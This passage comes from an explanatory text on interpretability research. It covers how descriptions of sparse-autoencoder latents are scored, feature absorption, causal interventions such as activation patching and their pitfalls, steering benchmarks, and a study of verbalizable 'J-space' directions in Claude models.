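
Researchers can test a description with varying strictness. In simulation, the method Bills and colleagues used, the scorer uses the description to predict the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, the scorer only judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, researchers mark tokens in each snippet, sometimes the wrong ones, and the scorer judges whether the marking is correct.

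Suppose the latent for going back is active only on the last word of "were forced to retreat". The table shows two possible simulations, treating each word as one token.

| Word | True strength | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| were | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| forced | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| retreat | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Correlation with true strength | | 0.98 | −0.33 |

The second prediction gets a negative score because it puts the activity on the wrong word. In detection, both predictions would count as correct, because both have the latent active somewhere in the snippet.

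Some real descriptions also score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues described one latent as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise such verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because most English sentences contain a linking verb and the scorer could not tell from the description which sentences activate the latent. A description of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise an address but could not tell which part of it would activate the latent. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings agreed best with the fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

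For a typical latent in one of their tests, the description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. Descriptions of individual neurons do much worse. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues described reached a simulation score of 0.8. They also object that a score depends on the scorer's skill as well as the description's quality. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores.

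A high score is evidence that the description predicts when the latent is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class this as evidence of association, which does not confirm that the latent plays a causal role in the network. Descriptions can also score well on latents from networks with random weights, so a high score does not show that the network learned anything.

### Specificity and sensitivity

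A description of a latent, such as "text in Arabic script", needs separate tests for specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the latent is active, and sensitivity is how often the latent is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians call these precision and recall, and use "specificity" for something else.) Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly gives some idea of its specificity but none of its sensitivity, because the latent is active on all of them.

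A description can get a high detection score even when the latent has very low sensitivity, meaning that it is rarely active on text that fits the description. Suppose a description fits 90% of the snippets that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. On a test with 100 snippets of each kind, a scorer that applies the description correctly will be right 90% of the time. But suppose the latent is active on only 1 in 1,000 snippets of ordinary text. In 100,000 snippets, it will be active on 100, of which 90 fit the description. Another 9,990 of the 99,900 snippets where it is inactive will also fit. The latent is therefore active on only 90 of the 10,080 snippets that fit, a sensitivity of 0.9%.

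The description in this example is far too broad, and random inactive snippets are too varied to test it closely. Paulo and colleagues suggest using snippets that activate similar latents instead. They note that many current descriptions don't distinguish a latent from others like it.

If a latent doesn't activate on text that fits its description, the problem could be with either the latent or the description. To distinguish the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a latent, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent.

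They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and included the 2,061 that were active often enough and stayed active reliably enough on shortened examples. Most had high sensitivity, but some with very good descriptions did not. Of the 1,347 latents with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new snippets, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth.

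The low sensitivity seems to be real, and not caused by new snippets that imitate the examples poorly, at least for fairly common latents that don't depend on long contexts. Annotators compared 62 snippets that had failed to activate a latent with examples that had activated it, without knowing which snippets were failures. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, almost the same as the 83% for snippets that did activate the latent.

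### Does a larger dictionary make latents less reliable?

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as size increased in all seven SAE designs they tried. Lower sensitivity is therefore a drawback of training a larger dictionary, the usual remedy for poor reconstruction.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later found a different main cause in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained Top-k SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of *k* (the number of strengths kept on each input), and measured sensitivity for rare latents, which they define as those active on 0.5–5% of inputs.

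| Change to the SAE | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents; 0.85–0.87 with a million | 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents |
| More latents active at once | Slightly higher sensitivity | 0.645, 0.591 and 0.497 with *k* = 32, 64 and 128 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the effect of *k* to how close together the strengths are near the cut-off. With a limit of 128, one latent ranked 128th on the original text but fell to 155th on the paraphrase and became inactive, though the meaning had not changed. Of the active latents closest to the cut-off, 94% became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

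The studies are easier to reconcile on dictionary size than on the number of active latents. On a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues also saw a small fall, from 0.672 to 0.647, when they quadrupled the dictionary and kept *k* at 64. Their result for *k* is the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found for the number of active latents. The difference may come from how Huang and colleagues tested their SAEs. They averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before checking which latents were active, although they had trained the SAEs on single-token vectors. They also looked at rare latents separately, and their common latents were much more stable, with sensitivity of at least 0.956 in both the smallest and the largest SAE they compared.

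They then added a term to the training loss that penalised an SAE when latents active on a text became inactive on its paraphrase. The penalty raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts they had not used to design it, and barely changed the reconstruction error. It helped a little in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma. Some loss of sensitivity is legitimate, because a latent that represents a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word.

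### Feature absorption

Latents can also have systematic gaps. Chanin and colleagues (2024) coined the term "feature absorption" for cases where a latent for a general concept doesn't activate because a latent for a narrower concept activates instead. For example, a latent for mathematics might activate on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, because algebra has its own latent.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a layer adds a unit vector *p* for any mathematical text and also adds a perpendicular unit vector *c* for algebra. Algebra then produces *p* + *c*. As with the red square in Smith's example, one latent along (*p* + *c*)/√2 can reconstruct this sum with a smaller penalty than two separate latents. Training therefore favours an algebra latent that points in this direction and a mathematics latent that is inactive on algebra.

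The encoder can easily learn to keep the mathematics latent inactive on algebra text. If that latent's encoder weights are *p* − *c*, its reading is 1 on other mathematics and 1 − 1 = 0 on algebra. The network still represents the algebra text as mathematics, because the reading along *p* is 1. So the gap is a fault of the SAE and not evidence that the network lacks a general mathematics feature.

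Ordinary scoring is unlikely to reveal the gap. If 1% of snippets are mathematical and a tenth of those are algebra, a random sample of 100 snippets will contain 0.1 algebra snippets on average. The description "mathematics" could therefore get an excellent score while being wrong about all of algebra. This matters if someone uses the latent as a detector, because a latent described as "harmful requests" might miss an entire kind of harmful request that a narrower latent has absorbed.

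### The Arabic-script latent as a complete case

The latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 shows what a thorough case for a description looks like. They did not rely on a language model's judgement. Instead, they used the characters in a text to estimate how much more probable it would be in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole:

score = log(P(text given Arabic script) / P(text))

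They used this score to measure specificity at different strengths. The share of tokens in Arabic script was 81% overall, but it rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its strength was above 5. The description is therefore accurate for strong activity but doubtful for weak activity. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activity matters more because it has a larger effect on the model's predictions. This effect is easy to show in their one-layer model but harder to show in deeper ones.

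Sensitivity was lower. In a random sample of text, the latent was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent specific to Arabic script was active on exactly those occurrences, as we would expect if it had absorbed them. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main latent was active only on the second, while a different latent was active on the first. Several latents therefore represent the script together, and no single one covers all of it.

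Over 40 million tokens, the latent's strength correlated at 0.74 with the score for Arabic script. For two rare things that are each either present or absent, the correlation is approximately the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. A correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.81 would imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. This estimate is rough because the latent's strength is graded.

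To test the latent's effects, the researchers first calculated from the model's weights how its direction changes the score of each possible next token. Most scores hardly changed, but a small separate group, mainly for Arabic characters or parts of them, rose sharply. When they set the latent to zero on one short Arabic passage, the model became worse at predicting every token in the script but better at predicting the full stop, which other scripts share. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed strength while the model continued the text, and the continuations also fitted the description.

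No single neuron could replace the latent. The researchers checked the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, and only one neuron had any Arabic text among them. Its examples were one in Arabic, eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic. The neuron that tracks the latent most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages, and it also made Russian and Korean tokens more likely.

The case is strong partly because simple rules about characters can identify a script. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule would work for a concept like fantasy games. For most latents, researchers need people or language models to judge whether the concept is present.

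### What failure to name a latent shows

A latent that neither people nor language models can describe may correspond to nothing in the network, but the usual procedure can also fail on a latent that corresponds to something real. A snippet of 32 tokens is too short to show a pattern that depends on a whole page. The latent may also have a clear effect on the output but no simple pattern in its inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although its description in terms of input text scored only 0.6 on detection. The latent could also carry an intermediate result, like the counter in Smith's example, or something people have no concept for.

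How much a failed description counts against a latent depends on how often the procedure fails on real and spurious latents. Suppose 80% of a dictionary's latents correspond to something in the network, and the procedure fails to describe 30% of those and 90% of the rest. Among the latents it fails to describe, 57% would still be real (0.24 out of 0.42). If it instead gave plausible descriptions to half of the spurious latents, the figure would rise to 71%. A missing description is therefore weak evidence against a latent, and weaker still when spurious latents are easy to describe.

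Whether a pattern is visible also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a latent may appear meaningless in the examples that activate it most strongly but have a consistent effect when researchers change it.

Several tests of a latent need no description of it. Tian and colleagues' method works from examples alone, so it can measure the sensitivity of an unnamed latent. Their annotators also judged well, without a description, whether a new snippet belonged with the others. A researcher could test specificity similarly by showing people some snippets that activate the latent and asking them to pick out more from a mixed set. If they succeed, the latent follows a pattern that people can recognise, even if they can't put it into words. If they fail,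 the researcher can still check whether the latent has a consistent effect on the output or whether another network can learn from it.

### Teaching unnamed concepts to chess grandmasters

One ambitious attempt to test unnamed features this way used the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so its network may represent ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas in the network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and tested each candidate by checking whether it could help another player solve new problems.

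They did not use an SAE. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in one layer that had a higher reading on the chosen line at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here *z⁺* is the activation vector for a position in the chosen line, and *z⁻* is the vector for the corresponding position in a worse line. When a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total weight magnitude, which favours directions that use few neurons. They checked the general method on concepts with human labels. In one layer, it ordered new positions correctly 99% of the time for the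 presence of particular pieces and 92% of the time for a standard set of strategic themes.

This produced many unnamed directions, some of which might apply to only one position. To filter them, the researchers first tested whether each one was teachable. They collected positions that exemplified the direction and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in them. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some of the positions, then tested it on the rest. For the concepts whose results they show, the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement that the student not already know the concept was strict, and this stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

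Next, they tested for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions along which each set varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 initial concepts would pass both tests. The novelty test compares positions, though, not what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but seldom reach a position where it applies.

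Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
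| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move creates a weakness that makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster instead made the natural move, moving the bishop directly to its final square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. Another concept, gaining space while behind in material, did not transfer as well. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

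All four players improved, but this is only modest evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The players were given different puzzles before and after the lesson, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain could come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The experiment on the student network did include such a comparison, and a similar one for people would teach them one concept and test them on another.

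But the scoring may have underestimated what the players learned. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose a different one.

Even if the players did learn the concepts, this would show only that the positions picked out by a direction share something useful. The players and the student network learned from positions and moves, not from the direction itself, so their learning would not show that AlphaZero uses the direction when it chooses a move.

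### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues wrote that communicating what only a machine knows may require new language, and they avoided the problem by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. They also measured how each concept related to ones that players already had names for. The concept about improving and restricting pieces, for instance, was most strongly related to gaining space and recapturing material. These relationships partly describe an unfamiliar concept without claiming that it is the same as any familiar one.

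Another option is to coin a word. Joshi and colleagues, citing Hewitt and colleagues (2025), say that interpretability research may uncover structure that people will need new words to describe. An automatic explainer has to use existing words, so it may choose a familiar concept that only roughly fits. A new word would avoid this weakness. Researchers could define it by examples, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles.

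But coining a word is no evidence that it refers to anything, since anyone can name an arbitrary set of texts. The word would have to pass the same tests as an ordinary description. People who had learned it from one set of examples should agree about which new texts it applies to, and the latent should be active on those texts and few others. MacCorquodale and Meehl warned against slipping from using a term as shorthand to treating it as the name of an entity. A new word makes this easier because, unlike "Arabic script", it has no established meaning to check the latent against.

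## What happens when a feature is changed

Even if a description accurately predicts when a latent is active, the network might not use that latent. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the latent's direction, run the rest of the network as usual and see how the output differs. The common methods are ablation, steering and interchange, and they support different claims.

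Ablation removes a latent's contribution. In the three-neuron layer, the vector (3, 4, 2) contains the latent with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 5, so subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (0, 0, 2). Some researchers instead set the strength to its average, here 2.5, which gives (1.5, 2, 2). If the output gets worse, something along the direction mattered on that input. But this doesn't show what the direction represents, and the network may also fail just because the edited vector is unlike any it normally produces.

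Steering adds a direction where it was absent or weak. For example, adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0, 2) gives (3, 4, 2). If a similar edit makes a language model write about bridges, this shows that later layers can respond to the direction in that way. But they may never do so on ordinary text, especially if the edit only works at many times the direction's usual strength.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, sets a latent to the strength it had on another input. The network itself produced both the original strength and the replacement, and the researcher can predict a specific output rather than only that the output will change. For example, if a latent represents whether a noun is singular or plural, giving it the strength it had on "the parents" while the model reads "the parent" should make the model continue with "are".

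### Testing a proposed variable

Causal abstraction, a theory developed by Atticus Geiger and others, makes this kind of prediction precise. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of a task and matches its variables to parts of the network. The model is a correct abstraction if changing a variable in it always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

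Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs 2(*a* + *b*) + *c*. A researcher proposes that it first computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then 2*s* + *c*. The network has two hidden neurons, with activations *a* + *b* + *c* and *a* + *b* − *c*, and its output is 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The projection of these activations onto the direction (1, 1)/√2 is proportional to *s*, although neither neuron's activation equals *s*.

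The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). The proposed model predicts that taking *s* from the source and *c* from the base will give 2 × 9 + 3 = 21.

| Taken from the source input | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6, 0) | 9 |
| Neuron 1 | (16, 0) | 24 |
| Neuron 2 | (6, 2) | 10 |
| Reading along (1, 1)/√2 | (12, 6) | 21 |
| Both neurons | (16, 2) | 25 |

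Only the interchange along the slanted direction gives 21. This result also counts against a rival model in which the direction carries *d* = 2*b* + *c* and the network then computes 2*a* + *d*. The rival gives the same output as the first model on every ordinary input, but for this interchange it predicts 2 × 1 + 17 = 19. If the source had been (4, 5, 9), both models would have predicted 21, so a researcher needs input pairs for which the models predict different outputs.

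The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define it as the fraction of input pairs on which the network's output after the interchange matches the causal model's. For language models, researchers usually compare only the most likely next token.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which direction to exchange. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction by adjusting it during training until exchanging it produces the outputs that the causal model predicts. But because DAS searches for an exchange that produces these outputs, it may find one that does so for the wrong reason.

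### Latents for subject-verb agreement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used interventions to find the SAE latents that the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B rely on for subject-verb agreement. They built pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Some openings put a phrase or clause between subject and verb, as in "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb has to agree with "girl".

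For each pair, they measured the model's preference for one verb form over the other, *m*, as a difference in log probability. The indirect effect of a latent is the change in *m* when the latent takes its strength from the other opening:

indirect effect = m(original opening, latent exchanged) − m(original opening)

Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every latent, so they estimated it from the slope of *m* with respect to the latent's strength. If a latent has strength 2 on the singular opening and 5 on the plural one, and the slope is 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. The slope can change between the two strengths, so they averaged it over ten points. They then averaged the estimates over many pairs and kept the latents whose effects exceeded a threshold. They treated the SAEs' reconstruction errors as extra nodes, so no part of the activations was missing.

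The latents and errors that pass the threshold form a circuit. To judge it, Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured *m* on new sentence pairs:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with everything averaged) / (m with the full model − m with everything averaged)

A circuit that works as well as the full model scores 1. The test excluded the first third of each circuit because latents in early layers respond to particular words, and the new sentences contained different words.

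About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When the circuits used neurons instead of latents, accounting for half the performance took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. Eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

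The comparison favours latents too much. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream. They also counted as neurons some vector entries that had not passed through a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. Arora and colleagues later measured at a better place in the block and found neuron circuits for agreement that were as small as latent circuits.

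For sentences with a relative clause, the researchers examined smaller circuits by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some latents detect the number of the main subject, and others promote the matching verb form. Latents that detect the boundaries of the clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the verb comes. In Gemma, other latents stay active from a noun until the end of its phrase and track the noun's number. This mechanism is plausible, but each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the account covers about a fifth of what the models do on this task.

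Marks and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions were good enough to act on. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted the profession, so the classifier could rely on either. A person then read the descriptions of the latents in its circuit and picked out those unrelated to the profession. Ablating these made the classifier generalise better. This improvement would be unlikely if the descriptions were badly wrong, though it doesn't show that each one was right.

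### An edit that creates the effect it finds

An interchange can produce exactly the predicted output even though the network never uses the direction to compute it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

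Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. Replacing the base value along this direction with the source value adds (1, 1, 0) to the hidden activations (1, 0, 1), giving (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the same as for the source input. The edit produces this match by using the variation in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one, but a researcher would conclude that the direction carries *x* to the output.

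Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When a text mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model keeps track of which name is repeated, and one block in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to find a direction among that block's neurons. Exchanging the activation along this direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas exchanging all the block's neurons at once increased it by 8%.

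The block has 3,072 neurons but passes only 768 numbers on to the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of their direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The disconnected part alone had no effect. By contrast, a direction that DAS found in the residual stream passed a similar check, with the effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (A figure above 100% means that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name.)

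Tanyel and Ayvaz note that it is disputed whether this should be called an illusion. One could say instead that the block contains two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel out. In the toy network, the distinction is arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues accept this but point out that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. They also expect to find a direction like this in nearly every block between two components that communicate, and they think it implausible that all those blocks contain perfectly cancelling copies of the variable.

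### When a part has more effect than the whole

As a simple safeguard, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of exchanging the entire activation vector at the same place. The entire vector includes whatever the direction carries, so a larger effect from the direction alone needs explaining.

Suppose that switching inputs changes a two-entry vector by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the entries. Swapping the whole vector changes the output by 1. The change has a component of 0.92 along the direction (0.92, 0.38), so swapping only that component changes the vector by 0.92 × (0.92, 0.38), or about (0.85, 0.35), and the output by about 1.20. The effect is larger because this swap also changes the second entry, which is the same for both inputs.

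The usual DAS training objective makes such directions likely because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in fourteen models on the last vector before the output, where exchanging the whole vector has exactly the same effect as switching the input. The median direction had between 1.64 and 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of switching the input, the directions' effects were typically within about 3% of it.

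At earlier layers of six small models, the learned directions had significantly larger effects than the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In one film review, exchanging the whole vector at a verb changed the model's verdict by 9% as much as switching the entire review did, while exchanging the learned direction changed it by 86% as much, mostly because later layers then attended more to the verb. A map of learned effects would therefore have marked the verb at that layer as important, although the model passes very little of its verdict through it.

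The training objective of an SAE does not include the effects of interventions, so training does not select directions for those effects. But a researcher who searches thousands of latents for the ones with the largest effects reintroduces some of that selection.

### Causes that an ablation misses

Ablation can also miss a cause. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that some components of language models are normally inactive on a task but take over when another component stops working. Suppose component A normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer and component B adds nothing, but B adds 2.5 when A is missing. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 0.5, so a researcher might conclude that A hardly matters.

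One remedy is to hold later components at their original values during the ablation. With B fixed at zero, removing A lowers the score by the full 3. Holding components fixed can also reveal that an edit works by an unusual route. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention of later layers, exchanging whole vectors kept 90% of its total effect. Without the freeze, the learned directions had a larger effect than the whole vectors, and freezing removed 58% of that extra effect.

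Dictionaries create a similar problem when they split one concept among several latents. The Anthropic dictionary has more than one latent for Arabic script, so if the main one is ablated, the others may be enough for the model to keep predicting Arabic. A small effect from ablating one latent is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the concept. Ablating the whole group would be a better test.

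### Reading a concept and changing it

The best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best one for changing it. In the earlier two-feature example, a layer adds (1, 0) for feature A and (0.6, 0.8) for feature B. A later neuron with weights (1, −0.75) responds to A but not B, and one with weights (0, 1.25) responds to B but not A. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises the reading of A by 1 and leaves the reading of B unchanged. Adding the first neuron's weights, scaled to length 1 as (0.8, −0.6), raises the reading of A by 1.25 but also lowers the reading of B by 0.75.

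In real models, the two kinds of direction differ greatly. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between the direction that determines the output and the average change in the last activation vector when the input is switched. The median angle was about 80 degrees, so most of the change is irrelevant to the choice between the two answers.

In an SAE, the encoder detects features, and researchers steer with the decoder's directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the decoder's directions are the natural candidates for features, because a good detector may include weights that cancel out other signals.

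In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on both tasks. They sampled 500 concepts per layer from written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, using two layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and two of the 9-billion-parameter one. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense, so a good detector had to tell the two apart.

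In the steering test, the model responded to ordinary instructions while the concept's direction was added, and another language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gave zero overall. The zero rule matters because a strong enough push along a direction for bridges, for example, can make a model mention them in every sentence while ignoring the question.

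Prompting the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, followed by finetuning. Methods based on directions were best at detecting concepts. One of these, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detection. ReFT-r1, a method trained for both tasks, was competitive on both.

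The comparison is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use SAEs to control a model, but it is weaker evidence about whether latents are features. The other methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE's latents had only automatic descriptions. Those descriptions cover what activates a latent, which may differ from what the latent makes the model write. The success of prompting doesn't count against a latent either, since a prompt can change activity throughout the model.

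Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much the labels mattered. They ran Gemma 2 on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched latents to users' tags for the posts. They kept latents that predicted a tag well and had some influence on the output, and chose a steering strength for each one. The selected latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights, but not as well as prompting. Because of this selection, the result shows that the dictionary contains some good steering directions, but it doesn't show that a typical latent steers well.

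### Moving a component's state to another prompt

A component can pass several causal tests and still not carry what researchers think it carries. Quirke (June 2026) tested this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Quirke moved the state of a head that seems to represent "add these" into a prompt that asked for subtraction, to see whether the model would add.

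In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of prompt, so the heads were necessary for clock-time problems. A simple classifier could usually identify the kind of problem the model was solving from selected heads. When Quirke ablated the most important head and then restored its original activations on the prompt, this reversed 82% of the damage.

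Quirke then moved that head's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Moving the state from a different subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, although this should not have favoured the addition answer. The head was therefore carrying something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

Eight heads or groups of heads had passed the earlier tests, including the repair on the prompt, but none passed this one. Quirke checked that the general method could detect a transferable state where one exists. In Qwen, a direction known to carry a comparison task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is closer to the main experiment. In a small model trained to add and subtract, only one of three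 training runs produced a compact state that could override the prompt.

The failures therefore do not show that these models lack a transferable representation of addition, which might be spread over many heads or lie in other components. Quirke also ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. Nor do the failures refute the modest claim that a head matters on the prompts where it was ablated. The subtraction-to-subtraction control was essential to the larger claim that a component represents an operation.

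### Concepts that a model is ready to name

In July 2026, researchers postulated a new structure inside Anthropic's Claude models and supported it mainly with interventions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes its main idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience (introduced in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). According to the theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once, and this is the part that people can report and reason with. The paper proposes that language models have something similar.

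The researchers started from the tokens in the model's vocabulary rather than from correlated neurons. For each token, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activation vector would affect the model's tendency to produce that token immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction per token, so each direction is labelled from the start. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are active above chance level at once. They account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so a researcher who relied on explained variance would have had little reason to notice them.

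The main intervention swaps the strengths of two directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts 8, and the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the prediction to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the answer that fit the new concept the most likely one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

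The researchers defined these directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing them would be expected to change the words. The "spider" direction might simply contain some of the direction for "8". To test this, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which swapping the concept and swapping the answer worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

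They also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation vector. They represented each intermediate concept independently, by averaging activation vectors over prompts that implied it in different ways. About 10–15% of the variance of each representation lay in the J-space. Swapping only this part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

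A similar comparison tested which concept the model reports thinking of, and gave 59% for the J-space part and 5% for the remainder. Here the researchers scaled both edits to the same size, so the test measures effect per unit of change rather than each part's usual contribution. The J-space part is normally almost four times smaller than the remainder, since it carries only about 6–7% of the variance. But in a related experiment, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, so scaling is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

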